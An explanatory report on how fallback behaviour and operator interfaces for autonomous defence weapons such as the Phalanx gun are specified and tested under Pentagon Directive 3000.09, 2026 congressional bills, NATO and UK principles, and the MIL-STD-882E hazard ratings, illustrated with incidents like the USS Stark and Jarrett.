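# Fallback behaviour and operator interfaces in autonomous defence systems: how the requirements are set and tested

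## What fallbacks and operator interfaces do

An autonomous defence system is a weapon that can find and attack targets by itself once a crew has switched it on. Armed forces have fielded such weapons for decades, mostly against threats that arrive too fast for people to handle. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* gives two American examples from the 1980s, the Army's Patriot missile system and the Navy's close-in ship guns, which can both detect and fire at an incoming threat faster than any human.

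An autonomous defence system can break down, lose its radio connection or meet conditions its designers did not plan for. Fallback behaviour is what the system does automatically when it detects one of these problems. It aims to bring the system to a safe state, such as weapons held or engine stopped. The operator interface consists of the displays, alarms and controls a person uses to monitor the system and step in when something looks wrong.

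### One engagement by a ship's gun

The Phalanx is a radar-guided 20 mm gun that American warships have carried since 1980. It is a ship's last defence against missiles and aircraft that have got past everything else. According to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021), it carries out the whole engagement on its own, from searching for a target to checking whether it has been destroyed. The crew control it from panels, including one in the combat information centre, the room from which they direct the ship in combat.

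The sequence begins with detection, when the ship's radar scans the surrounding air and treats an echo that stands out from the background as a contact. If the radar misses a missile, the later steps don't follow unless a person notices it. On 17 May 1987 an Iraqi fighter fired two Exocet anti-ship missiles at the American frigate Stark in the Persian Gulf. The Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says* reported that week that the ship's captain, Glenn Brindel, said he had no warning of a launch until a lookout saw the missile. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report* adds that the lookout's report reached the combat information centre, but nobody passed it on to the tactical action officer, who was running the ship's defence.

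Next the computer joins successive contacts into a track, an estimate of where the object is and where it is heading. A track can drop out, or jump from one object to another nearby. The crew can check a track against the ship's other radars if they have time.

The computer then classifies the track by testing it against its criteria for a threat, such as speed and heading. An error at this stage makes the gun target the wrong object. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, the battleship Missouri released chaff, a radar-reflecting material used as a decoy. The crew of the nearby frigate Jarrett had already set their Phalanx to engage automatically. The gun locked on to the chaff and fired, and some of the rounds hit the Missouri, according to TWZ's *Battleship Missouri's Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video*. Newer versions give operators more information at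 this stage. *Last line of defense*, by the manufacturer RTX, mentions control stations where operators can see and identify a target before the gun engages it.

In automatic mode the program proceeds to fire, while in manual mode it displays a recommendation and an operator fires. Leaving the decision to a person does not remove error. During an exercise in June 1996, the Japanese destroyer Yuugiri shot down an American A-6E Intruder, whose two aviators ejected safely. A Japanese inquiry found that the gunnery officer had ordered fire before confirming the aircraft's position, and it faulted the captain for missing the mistake, according to The Virginian-Pilot's *Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese* (1996). A mechanical failure in the ship's Phalanx was suspected at first, as TWZ's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane* recounts.

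The gun fires 4,500 rounds a minute, or 75 a second, against missiles. An operator can stop it with a manual override, but the gun fires 150 rounds if the operator takes two seconds to react. In the last step, kill assessment, the computer classifies the missile as destroyed or still flying. If it wrongly classifies the missile as destroyed, the gun stops too early. The opposite error keeps the gun firing at debris, which can empty a full magazine of 1,550 rounds in about 21 seconds.

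Operators may have only seconds to intervene. *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (Navy Times, 2024) cites a defence official's account of the destroyer using its Phalanx against a missile that had come that close in the Red Sea in January 2024. The official would not say why the ship's longer-range weapons had not dealt with it sooner. An Exocet, at roughly 600 miles an hour, covers a nautical mile in about seven seconds. That is the operator's time budget, the time left to notice, understand, decide and act before it is too late to intervene. With so little time, people have most of their influence earlier. The crew choose the mode beforehand, and they can order hold fire, which blocks new engagements while the sensors keep working.

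### Who selects the target, and who can stop the attack

Much of the vocabulary in this field comes from the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that sets Pentagon policy on these weapons. It sorts them by the operator's role:

- An autonomous weapon system can, once activated, select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.
- A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group; a type of tank does not.
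- An operator-supervised system is an autonomous weapon system whose operator can step in and end engagements, including after a weapon failure, "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".

Because of that last phrase, a working stop button satisfies the definition only if someone can reach it before the harm is done.

A second set of terms describes the human as in, on or out of "the loop". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches "in the loop" to semi-autonomous weapons, "on the loop" to supervised ones and "out of the loop" to fully autonomous ones. These labels describe a weapon as a whole, so they are somewhat imprecise for design work, because a person could act at several points in an engagement. More exact terms are "consent", where the system waits for a person to approve, and "veto", where it proceeds unless a person objects. The same Phalanx hardware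 works by consent in manual mode and by veto in automatic mode.

Operators cannot supervise or stop some weapons after launch. In *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), published by the think tank CNAS, former US deputy secretary of defence Robert Work describes an extreme case. A dispenser glides over a group of vehicles and releases 40 small munitions, each of which picks out a vehicle and attacks it within seconds. The Pentagon classes this weapon as semi-autonomous because a person chose the group. It would take 40 operators to approve each munition's attack individually. Work argues that real-time supervision in every case is neither realistic nor desirable, while others hold that meaningful control requires the power to deactivate a weapon at any step. Once the munitions have left the dispenser, only behaviour built into them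 can deal with a fault.

Policy can also change a weapon's category without any change to its engineering. Anduril, an American defence company, has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator "on the loop". Its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must still make the final call on each engagement, and Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* points out that this amounts to requiring the operator's consent. The definitions may also change, because a White House memorandum of 2026 told the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days.

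All these arrangements are meant to prevent unintended engagements, which are uses of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to attack. The Department of Defense also counts unacceptable collateral damage. An unintended engagement can happen without a broken part. The department's definition of "failure" includes human error, jamming, decoys and unanticipated battlefield situations as well as malfunctions and coding errors, so a gun that mistakes friendly chaff for a missile has failed even if all its circuits work.

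### Stopping, carrying on, and carrying on with less

A fail-safe system moves to a harmless state when something goes wrong. Some land mines, for instance, need battery power to detonate, so they become inert when the battery runs out.

A fail-operational design keeps working after a failure by switching to a backup. According to Just Security, earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, a small drone that carries a warhead into its target, could keep pursuing an already selected target after losing the data connection. Onboard guidance took over from the pilot, who could then no longer call off the attack.

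In degraded operation, which lies between the two, the system continues with reduced performance or fewer functions. On the night of the Stark attack, the automatic detector-tracker for the ship's air search radar was out of action. The crew still followed the Iraqi fighter on two search radars, but with less automation.

Most civilian machinery has an obvious fail-safe option. A passenger lift that detects a fault can stop and hold its brakes, which keeps the people inside safe at almost any hour and on almost any floor. A defence system protects people by acting, so when it stops, the protection stops too. Making a mine inert removes the danger to a farmer who walks over it, but also the mine's ability to hold up an enemy column.

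The Stark's Phalanx gun shows the danger of holding fire. Brindel told reporters that the crew normally kept it in manual mode because in automatic it might shoot at low-flying aircraft that were not hostile. That was a sensible worry, because the gulf was crowded and the rules in force treated Iraqi aircraft as friendly. Two missiles then struck the ship about 30 seconds apart and killed 37 sailors. The gun did not fire, but accounts of its exact state differ. Brindel said his crew were switching it from manual to automatic when the first missile exploded. The formal investigation of 1987, which the U.S. Navy (2018) has since made public, found that it was still in standby. The Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack* reported that the Navy's investigators also concluded that the combat system could have defended the ship "if properly employed".

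Four years after the Stark, the Jarrett's crew made the opposite choice, and their gun fired on a friendly battleship. Holding fire would have been right for the Jarrett but was disastrous for the Stark. No setting of the gun is safe in both situations. The designer can't be sure in advance which one the gun will face, and the gun can't reliably detect it. The Department of Defense accepts this in its definition of failure, under which reducing the risk of unintended engagements to acceptable levels "does not mean" reaching the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets".

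### Why the two need one design

Fallback behaviour and the operator interface back each other up. When a system has a fault it cannot handle automatically, it can hand the problem to the operator. American policy provides for this by requiring a weapon that cannot complete an engagement as its commander intended either to end the engagement or to obtain more operator input. When the operator is absent, slow or overloaded, the only response is whatever the system does automatically.

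The Stark's Phalanx gun was in standby, so someone had to bring it into action. The U.S. Navy investigation found that the technician assigned to operate both the gun and a separate fire-control radar had left the combat information centre on personal business, and that nobody was at the weapons control officer's position when the fighter began its attack run. An official quoted by the Associated Press in the Los Angeles Times' *Stark's Missile System May Have Been Malfunctioning* said that the Phalanx should have sounded an alarm even in manual mode. The alarm would have been of limited use with nobody at the console.

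When separate teams design a fallback and an operator interface, each can easily make a false assumption about the other's work. In an invented example, the designers of a ship's gun decide that after a tracking fault it will hold fire and ask the operator to take over. The interface designers, working from a different document, allow ten seconds for the operator to read the alert, find the target on a camera and give consent. If the fault occurs when an incoming missile is seven seconds away, the handover comes too late, even though both teams have met their specifications. The console might also look the same in hold fire as in normal operation. The crew would then believe that the gun was covering them and would not think to turn the ship or launch decoys.

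The problem is harder when a single cause can disable both the operator's control and the fallback. Jamming can cut the radio link that carries a supervisor's veto to a drone, and it can also block the satellite navigation the drone needs for its fallback of flying home. Damage to a ship can likewise disable both. According to Brindel, the first missile knocked out the Stark's electronics half a minute before the second arrived.

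A shared cause of failure can make it much more likely that the fallback and the supervisor fail together. Suppose that when the main controller goes wrong, the fallback fails 1 time in 100 and the supervisor fails to step in 1 time in 10. If the two failures are independent, both happen with probability 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 1 time in 1,000. Now suppose that jamming disables both in 2 per cent of cases. The probability rises about twentyfold, to 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001, which is about 0.021, or 1 time in 48. Almost all of this risk comes from the jamming, so making the fallback ten times more reliable would hardly reduce it.

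A separate route for warnings helps with this, if it is quick enough. In December 2024 the American cruiser Gettysburg fired missiles at two friendly Super Hornet jets over the Red Sea, hitting one. The first clear warning outside the ship came from a legal officer elsewhere in the strike group, who saw friendly markings on a contact that had been mistaken for an incoming cruise missile. The words "Stop shooting at us" soon came over a voice circuit, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*. The warning bypassed the cruiser's own picture of the battle but came after the shooting had started.

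Adding a data link to a weapon also has drawbacks. In the years after the 1991 Gulf War, the United States developed LOCAAS, a small flying weapon that could search 62 square miles for missile launchers and destroy whatever matched its target library. It passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it because its leaders thought the risk of unintended engagements was too high. A data link would have let the weapon request an operator's approval before attacking. But it would also have added cost and what the CNAS paper calls "new operational vulnerabilities", since an enemy can attack a link. The designers would then have had to decide what the weapon should do if it found a target and received no reply.

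## What directives, laws and treaties require

American policy answers part of the question that LOCAAS raised. A weapon in difficulty must end the engagement or obtain an operator's input, so it may not continue simply because the operator has not replied. The policy does not specify how the weapon ends the engagement, how long it waits for a reply or what the operator sees in the meantime. Most requirements in this field likewise describe a result and leave the engineering, and often the pass mark, to the people who build and test the weapon.

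### The Pentagon's directive

The Department of Defense reissued Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, in January 2023. The directive is an internal order, not a law. It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons from design to use in combat. It does not cover mines, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by wire or laser, unarmed vehicles or cyber weapons.

The directive requires weapons to be "sufficiently robust to minimize the probability and consequences of failures". Requiring a second sensor to agree before a gun fires lowers the probability of shooting at the wrong object, and limiting how many rounds the gun fires before a person has to re-enable it reduces the consequences. Fallbacks mostly limit consequences, because they start once something has gone wrong. The directive asks for an acceptable level of risk, not the lowest possible, but gives no figure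 for it. The under secretary of defence for research and engineering oversees the setting of minimum thresholds of risk and reliability.

The clause on engagements comes closest to prescribing a fallback. A weapon must complete its engagements within a timeframe, a geographic area and other constraints that match the intentions of its commander and operators. If it can't, it must end the engagement or obtain input.

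Suppose a commander sends an armed drone to search a ten-kilometre square of sea for half an hour. In the 29th minute it finds a boat that fits its target description, but it needs two more minutes to get there. It has to turn away at minute 30 unless an operator extends the time. To comply, the drone needs a working clock, a reliable position and a rule for what to do after turning away. If it loses satellite navigation, its position may be too uncertain to confirm that it is inside the square. The directive does not specify whether that uncertainty counts as being unable to comply, but a cautious designer would assume that it does.

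The directive also sets three duties for the interface:

- Trained operators must find it readily understandable. For example, it can clearly indicate which actions the operator needs to perform and which the system will perform.
- It must give transparent feedback on the status of the system.
- It must provide clear procedures for trained operators to activate and deactivate system functions.

A console that looks the same in hold fire as in normal operation would breach the duty on status. The duty on deactivation concerns procedures and sets no time limit, so a correct but slow sequence of menus could satisfy it. For operator-supervised weapons, the definition's reference to unacceptable damage partly makes up for the missing time limit.

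#### What changed between 2012 and 2023

The 2023 text replaced a version that the Department of Defense issued in November 2012 and amended in 2017 for administrative purposes only. Several of the 2023 changes affect design work.

| Subject | 2012 version | 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| What testing and training must achieve | "Ensure" that weapons perform as required | Provide "sufficient confidence" that they do |
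| Limits on an engagement | Timeframe | Timeframe, geographic area and other relevant constraints |
| If the weapon cannot keep to the limits | End the engagement or "seek" operator input | End the engagement or "obtain" operator input |
| Policy on failures | Minimise failures that could lead to unintended engagements or loss of control | Minimise the probability and consequences of failures |
| Understandable interface | No example | Example added: show which actions fall to the operator and which to the system |
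| Feedback on status | "Traceable" | "Transparent" |
| Activating and deactivating functions | Clear procedures | Clear procedures |

The change from "seek" to "obtain" matters most for fallbacks. A weapon that requests input, gets no reply and continues has sought input without obtaining it, and a manufacturer could have argued that it complied with the older wording.

"Traceable" and "transparent" also suggest different designs, although the directive defines neither word. Feedback is traceable if someone can follow it back to its source, perhaps after the event, and transparent if it shows the operator what the system is doing now. The change from "ensure" to "sufficient confidence" better reflects the limits of testing, which cannot prove that a weapon will never fail, but someone now has to decide how much confidence is sufficient. The 2023 version also omits the 2012 version's clause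 on lost communications.

#### Who checks, and when

Some autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Before development, the officials must verify that the weapon will end an engagement or obtain input when it cannot keep to its limits. Before fielding, they must verify that the interface is understandable, gives transparent feedback and has clear procedures for activating and deactivating functions.

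This timing allows the mismatch described earlier between a fallback and an interface designed by separate teams. A fallback that relies on operator input can pass the pre-development review before anyone has shown that an operator can respond in time. The officials must verify at that stage that the design allows appropriate human judgement, so they could ask for evidence about the interface. A programme would benefit from offering this evidence even if they don't ask, since changing a design on paper is cheaper than changing a finished weapon.

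Many defensive weapons are exempt from both reviews. The exemption covers operator-supervised weapons that protect bases or crewed platforms against time-critical or saturation attacks, which arrive very fast or in very large numbers, provided the weapons target objects rather than people. A Phalanx on a warship is exempt, for example. The 2023 version extended the exemption to weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels. Designers of exempt weapons still have to meet the requirements on failures, engagements and interfaces, but the three senior officials do not check that they have. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the reviews for other weapons in cases of urgent military need.

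The 2023 version may soon be replaced. The White House memorandum NSPM-11, dated 5 June 2026, ordered an update within 90 days, and that deadline passed on 3 September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version, so designers still have to work from the 2023 one.

### The design requirements in the Senate bills

The directive's central requirement is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". That phrase has lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). In June 2026 several senators proposed more specific laws, including Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), a bill on design and safety requirements for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

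The list that went furthest through the Senate began in the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026), a bill that Mark Kelly introduced on 4 June as S. 4682. It would oblige the secretary of defence to ensure that an autonomous weapon, "to the maximum extent practicable":

- allows operators to supervise it during a mission;
- includes mechanisms that allow commanders or operators to intervene in its use of force or terminate it;
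- includes "fail-safe mechanisms to enable manual control" when it is degraded, jammed, spoofed with false signals or under attack;
- provides enough information about its status and decision logic for operators to understand, oversee and control its behaviour;
- keeps records of target selection data, decision logic and operators' actions, so that investigators can review an engagement afterwards;
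- operates consistently with the law, the rules of engagement and Pentagon policy.

The items on status information and records go beyond the directive's interface duties. "Decision logic" means that the operator should learn why the system chose a target as well as what state it is in. That is fairly simple for a gun that tests speed and heading against fixed criteria, since the console can display the values. It is harder for image-recognition software trained on examples, which may have no short list of reasons to display. An operator with seven seconds could not read a long explanation, so designers can keep the live display brief and save the detail for the record. Records would also help settle disputes like the one over whether the Stark's gun was in standby or on its way to automatic mode.

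A more basic problem with the item on manual control is that it uses "fail-safe" to describe a handover to a person, whereas a fail-safe mechanism normally puts a machine into a harmless state. A handover may work on a ship with a trained crew at the console, but a jammed drone may have no link through which a person could take control. Even with a good link, the handover helps only if the operator has time to understand the situation. Kelly's bill addresses part of this by requiring regular assessments of whether operators can still identify targets and assess threats manually.

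#### The qualifiers

The phrase "to the maximum extent practicable" applies to all six items. It is fairly demanding, because a manufacturer who leaves something out has to show that including more was not practicable. It can have little effect on the legal compliance item, since the law of war applies whether or not compliance is convenient.

The items on supervision, intervention and manual control have an additional qualifier, "when appropriate given system design". This is sensible because a homing missile may have no data link, and an interceptor may reach its target before anyone can reconsider. Without the qualifier, a strict reader could conclude that such weapons were unlawful, although armed forces have used them for decades.

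If supervision or manual control is required only where appropriate to a system's design, designers can avoid the requirement through the design they choose. For example, a company could leave the data link out of a drone to save money, then argue that supervision is not appropriate for a drone without one. The requirement should have influenced the decision about whether to fit the link. Similarly, if a drone can't receive commands while jammed, the company could argue that manual control is not appropriate given its design. The requirement would then not apply during jamming, which is one of the situations for which the senators wrote it.

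#### What the Senate's defence bill changed

On 15 June the Senate Armed Services Committee reported its annual defence bill, *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), which includes a version of the list. The Arms Control Association traces most of the committee's language to a bill from the senior Democrats Jack Reed and Chris Coons, with substantial portions from Kelly's. The committee's bill would make it Pentagon policy to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI, to the extent practicable, while providing appropriate human oversight.

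Section 1647 repeats Kelly's six items with both qualifiers, but strengthens the item on intervention, which would have to be possible "at all stages" of a mission. It also contains a separate duty, with neither qualifier, for operators to retain a means to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that show unintended or illegal behaviour. Read alone, this duty would rule out a weapon that nobody can reach after launch, but it might not if read with the qualified list. The committee did not explain in the section how the two fit together, so a manufacturer and a critic could each cite the passage that suits them.

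The section partly addresses the circular argument about design. Before prototyping or formal development, a senior official would have to verify that the design can accommodate varying levels of human oversight "without requiring redesign". This would make it harder for the company in the example to leave out the data link and later use its absence as an excuse.

The committee also tried to define "appropriate levels of human judgment". At Level 1, a weapon poses little or no risk to human life or safety if it fails to act as designed, and at Level 2 the risk is moderate to high. The levels grade the danger of a failure, which is useful for deciding how much testing a weapon needs, but the definition does not cover how much judgement a person should exercise at either level.

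Another change in the Senate text could weaken the fallback requirement, perhaps by accident. The directive requires designers to make a weapon keep to its limits, and also requires the weapon to end the engagement or obtain input if it cannot. The Senate text requires the weapon to end the engagement or obtain input only "if not designed" to keep engagements within the limits. Read literally, the text would require no fallback for a weapon designed to stay inside its search area, even though a navigation fault could carry it outside. Fallbacks are meant for such faults, so a careful programme would follow the directive's wording.

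#### Which weapons the Senate list leaves out

Section 1647 makes a wide exception to its design list for operator-supervised weapons that engage objects to intercept time-critical or saturation attacks. This would exclude the ship guns and air-defence missiles that make up much of the existing stock of autonomous weapons. The directive exempts many of the same weapons from senior review but still holds them to its duties on failures and interfaces, whereas the bill would exempt them from such duties.

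The Senate text also defines autonomous weapons more narrowly than the directive does. Under the directive, a weapon counts as autonomous even if a person has selected the type of target, but not the specific target. Under the Senate text, a weapon does not count as autonomous solely because it uses terminal guidance, the steering in the last part of its flight, to find and track a class of target that a person designated before launch. Some weapons that the Pentagon now calls autonomous could therefore stop being classified that way without any change in how they work.

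Section 1653 would cover some of the excluded weapons. It would give the secretary of defence 180 days to issue regulations for any weapon with autonomous or AI-enabled functions, including a rule that its design be consistent with Directive 3000.09 or its successor. The directive's interface requirements would then rest on a law as well as an internal order. Exercises and training would also have to assess automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for contrary evidence, and whether operators can question, override or disengage the system. The committee qualified this requirement too, with the words "as appropriate given the design of the system".

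### The House text of December 2026

The House Armed Services Committee released the final version of the defence bill on 8 December 2026 (Smith, *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*, 2026). The Senate's sections 1647 and 1653 will bind the Pentagon only if the enacted law contains them. Until then, designers can use them as a guide to what Congress may require, but not as a specification.

Two sections of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) cover autonomy in specific equipment. Section 226 concerns "operational autonomy requirements for unmanned surface vessels" (crewless boats and ships). Directive 3000.09 applies to such a vessel only if it carries weapons. Section 113 concerns standards for networked, autonomous weapons that protect against small drones.

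The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* contains an earlier draft of the counter-drone section, from May 2026. The draft would have given the Army 180 days to set standards for systems that protect its vehicles. The systems would have had to combine sensors, a network that passes targets from one vehicle to another, and "autonomous kinetic effects capable of neutralizing threats with minimal operator intervention". The draft did not require a fallback or an operator interface, although it allowed the secretary of the Army to add other requirements.

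Minimal intervention is a reasonable aim against a small drone that appears a few seconds before it hits. But passing targets between vehicles creates new ways to fail. If one vehicle misidentifies an object and another fires at it, the firing crew may have no independent view of the target. The Army would have to address this through the directive's general duties or its own standards. Weapons that defend crewed vehicles can also qualify for the exemption from senior review, in which case fewer outsiders would check the result.

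### "Governable" AI at the Pentagon, in NATO and in Britain

In February 2020 the US Department of Defense adopted five ethical principles for AI, which it later wrote into the 2023 directive. Under the "governable" principle, the department will design AI to fulfil its intended functions, with the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences. It must also be possible to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that show unintended behaviour.

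This covers cases that the clause on engagements misses. When the Jarrett's gun fired at chaff, it may well have been within any time and area limits its crew had in mind, but its behaviour was still unintended. The chaff had met the gun's criteria for a threat, so the gun could not have detected the error by checking its own rules, and another sensor or a person would have had to detect it.

The Pentagon's wording does not specify whether the machine or a human does the detecting and deactivating. A run-time monitor, a separately checked component that watches the main controller, could arguably satisfy the wording with no operator present. The defence bill in the U.S. Senate would settle this by requiring "human operators" to retain both abilities.

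NATO adopted a principle of governability in its 2021 AI strategy. The wording is close to the Pentagon's but adds a requirement for appropriate human-machine interaction. It also gives disengagement and deactivation as examples of the steps that must be available, which leaves more room for degraded operation or a change of mode. That suits defensive weapons, because switching them off is sometimes the most dangerous choice.

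Britain has no principle with that name, but the Ministry of Defence's 2022 principles require clear human responsibility for AI-enabled systems and defined means of human control throughout their lives. JSP 936, the ministry's 2024 rulebook, directs project teams on how to apply those principles. The British wording starts with who is responsible and how they exercise control, while the American and NATO wording starts with what must be possible when a system misbehaves. A team building a system for both Britain and the United States would need to document both.

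### Treaty law and the UN talks

No treaty specifically on autonomous weapons is in force, but the general law of war applies to them. Its closest rule to a duty to stop is in Additional Protocol I of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions, which requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or has special protection, or that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. The United States has not joined the protocol, but the Pentagon's directive requires a legal review of each weapon under the law of war.

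The duty to cancel an attack sets few design requirements, and it depends on new information reaching someone who can still act on it. If a weapon cannot receive a recall order, its users must make more of the judgement before launch, for instance by choosing a shorter search time or an area without civilians. Older treaties on mines and torpedoes are more specific and require certain types to become harmless by themselves.

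Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty whose protocols restrict arms such as mines and incendiary weapons. Their group of experts, which works by consensus, agreed in 2019 on 11 non-binding principles, one of which makes risk assessment and mitigation part of the design, testing and deployment of a weapon. In 2023 the group agreed that states should, when necessary, limit the types of target a weapon can engage and the duration, area and scale of its operation, and should train its operators. The Pentagon's clause on engagements sets similar limits and also specifies what must happen when a weapon cannot keep to them.

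Later drafts from the group's chair centre on human judgement and control that suit the context, a standard about as flexible as the Pentagon's "appropriate levels". The group's mandate called for it to report to the treaty's review conference in November 2026. Any new protocol would take effect six months after 20 states had accepted it, and would bind only states that accepted it. Even if diplomats agree on one, manufacturers will therefore depend on national rules for some time.

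### Can anyone test flexible wording?

Nearly all these documents rely on words such as "appropriate", "sufficient", "clear" and "practicable". Defenders of this wording can point to the range of weapons it covers. A rule that gave every operator at least ten seconds to veto an attack would forbid a Phalanx in automatic mode from firing at an Exocet a nautical mile away, because the missile would arrive sooner than that. The same rule would be far too lax for a drone that circles for half an hour, whose operator could have several minutes. Fixed numbers also go out of date as weapons and threats change, and an enemy might exploit a published threshold.

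Critics can reply that no system can fail a requirement that has no pass mark. In a hypothetical trial, 20 trained operators watch a console as a gun goes into hold fire during a simulated attack, and 17 notice within three seconds. One reviewer might accept 85 per cent as "transparent feedback", while another might object that three crews in 20 would wrongly believe they had protection. Both readings are consistent with the directive. Managers of a late, over-budget programme will be tempted to choose the favourable one, particularly if they decide after seeing the results. Independent testers could challenge that choice, but the Arms Control Association notes that the Pentagon's 2026 budget request would cut the operational test office's funding by two-thirds.

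The critics are right about the wording on its own, but the directive also makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing "concrete, testable requirements" for the parts of a weapon that do not use AI, and for working with the Pentagon's chief AI officer on testable versions of the ethical principles. Flexible wording can work in a document that covers every weapon if someone turns it into numbers for each weapon before the trial. The console for the gun in the example would have failed its trial if the requirement had been, for example, that it show hold fire within half a second and that at least 95 per cent of trained operators report it correctly within two seconds.

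"When appropriate given system design" is harder to turn into a testable requirement, because no trial result can show whether a design should have allowed supervision. The practical safeguard is for the team to record, before the design is fixed, which forms of supervision it considered, what each would have cost and why it rejected them. A reviewer could then challenge the lack of a data link while there was still time to fit one.

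## Identifying failures and rating the hazard

Before a team can set a pass mark for a fallback, it must list the failures the fallback has to handle and estimate the harm each could do. American defence programmes do this under MIL-STD-882E, the current edition of the Department of Defense's standard *System Safety* (2012). It defines a hazard as a condition that could lead to a mishap, and a mishap as an event that unintentionally causes death, injury, or damage to equipment, property or the environment. Risk combines a mishap's severity with its probability.

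The Pentagon amended 882E in September 2023 as part of a plan to reduce harm to civilians. A working group then listed 62 gaps in the standard, according to a Pentagon briefing by DeLuca and Vega (2024), *MIL-STD-882E*. The group could recommend revising the standard, cancelling it or adopting one from outside government. A revision would come out in stages, beginning with 882F, which the Pentagon does not appear to have published. Safety rules that an Air Force test centre issued in May 2026 still cite the amended 882E.

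### Severity, probability and who signs

The standard has four severity categories. A mishap is catastrophic if it could kill or totally and permanently disable someone, or cost $10 million or more. It is critical if it could cause permanent partial disability, put at least three people in hospital, or cost from $1 million up to $10 million. It is marginal if it could cause lost working days or cost at least $100,000, and negligible if it could cause only less than that. One possible death is enough for the top category, so a fault that could kill one deckhand gets the same severity rating as one that could bring down an airliner.

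The mandatory definitions describe probability in words, such as "likely to occur often in the life of an item". An appendix gives example numbers, shown below with the risk level for each combination.

| Probability level | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, Frequent: 1 in 10 or more | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| B, Probable: 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | High | High | Serious | Medium |
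| C, Occasional: 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| D, Remote: 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| E, Improbable: under 1 in a million | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A sixth level, F, is for hazards that the designers have eliminated. Almost any unintended engagement could kill someone, so unintended engagements belong in the catastrophic column, where the lowest rating is Medium unless the hazard has been eliminated.

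The rating determines who may accept the risk. Under the Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.88* (2020), an instruction on engineering, only the component acquisition executive, who heads buying for a service such as the Navy, can accept a High risk. A program executive officer, who oversees a group of programmes, can accept a Serious risk, and the programme's manager can accept a Medium or Low one. A representative of the future users must formally agree before anyone accepts a Serious or High risk. A manager who wants to avoid taking a catastrophic hazard to the acquisition executive therefore has a reason to prefer an estimated probability of 1 in 1,100, which makes the risk Serious, to one of 1 in 900, which makes it High.

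The matrix suits hazards in which a weapon hurts people by firing, but it is less clear how to treat a weapon that fails to fire. The standard counts a function as safety-critical if its failure to operate would directly result in a catastrophic or critical mishap, which seems to include a ship's last defence. But an analyst could argue that the Iraqi missiles killed the Stark's sailors, not the gun that failed to fire, and leave that failure off the hazard list. Every fallback that holds fire would then appear to improve safety without adding any risk. If the team lists both hazards, it can see when a fallback reduces one by increasing the other.

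The standard also ranks the ways of reducing a risk. The team should first try to remove the hazard by choosing a different design. If that is not possible, it should alter the design to make a mishap less likely or less severe. Engineered devices that interrupt the sequence of events rank third, followed by warnings, then signs, procedures, training and protective equipment. A fallback that holds fire automatically is an engineered device and an alarm on the operator's console is a warning, so the fallback generally ranks above the interface.

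The Arnold Engineering Development Complex, an Air Force test centre, puts the probability of human error in safety-critical work at 0.001 to 0.1 in *The Department of the Air Force Mishap Prevention Program* (2026). Analysts there who count a human action as a major safeguard cannot rate the mishap as less likely than level C. For a catastrophic hazard, level C means a High risk on the Pentagon's matrix. The rule applies only at the test centre, and weapons programmes elsewhere can give operators more credit as a safeguard if they have the evidence.

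### How a claim about the operator changes the software checks

Engineers can estimate how often a gearbox will break from past failures. Past failures are a poor guide to new software, because software does not wear out and most of it is specific to one weapon. The Pentagon's standard therefore rates software by how severe a mishap could be and how much control the software has over dangerous hardware. The rating sets a minimum set of checks, not a level of risk. In the standard's table, categories 1 to 3 also require in-depth safety testing, as does category 4 when the mishap is catastrophic.

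| Software control category | What the software does | Analysis required if catastrophic | Analysis required if critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Autonomous | Controls dangerous hardware with no possibility of planned, safe detection and intervention | Requirements, architecture, design, code | Requirements, architecture, design, code |
| 2, Semi-autonomous | Controls dangerous hardware but leaves time for independent safeguards, or displays information on which an operator must act immediately | Requirements, architecture, design, code | Requirements, architecture, design |
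| 3, Redundant fault-tolerant | Issues commands that a person or another system must complete, with several independent safeguards | Requirements, architecture, design | Requirements, architecture |
| 4, Influential | Informs an operator who does not need to act to prevent a mishap | Requirements, architecture | None, only safety testing |
| 5, No safety impact | Has no control over dangerous hardware and supplies no safety information | None | None |

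These category names do not match those in Directive 3000.09, which classifies whole weapons. The standard classifies individual software functions, so one gun can contain functions from all five categories.

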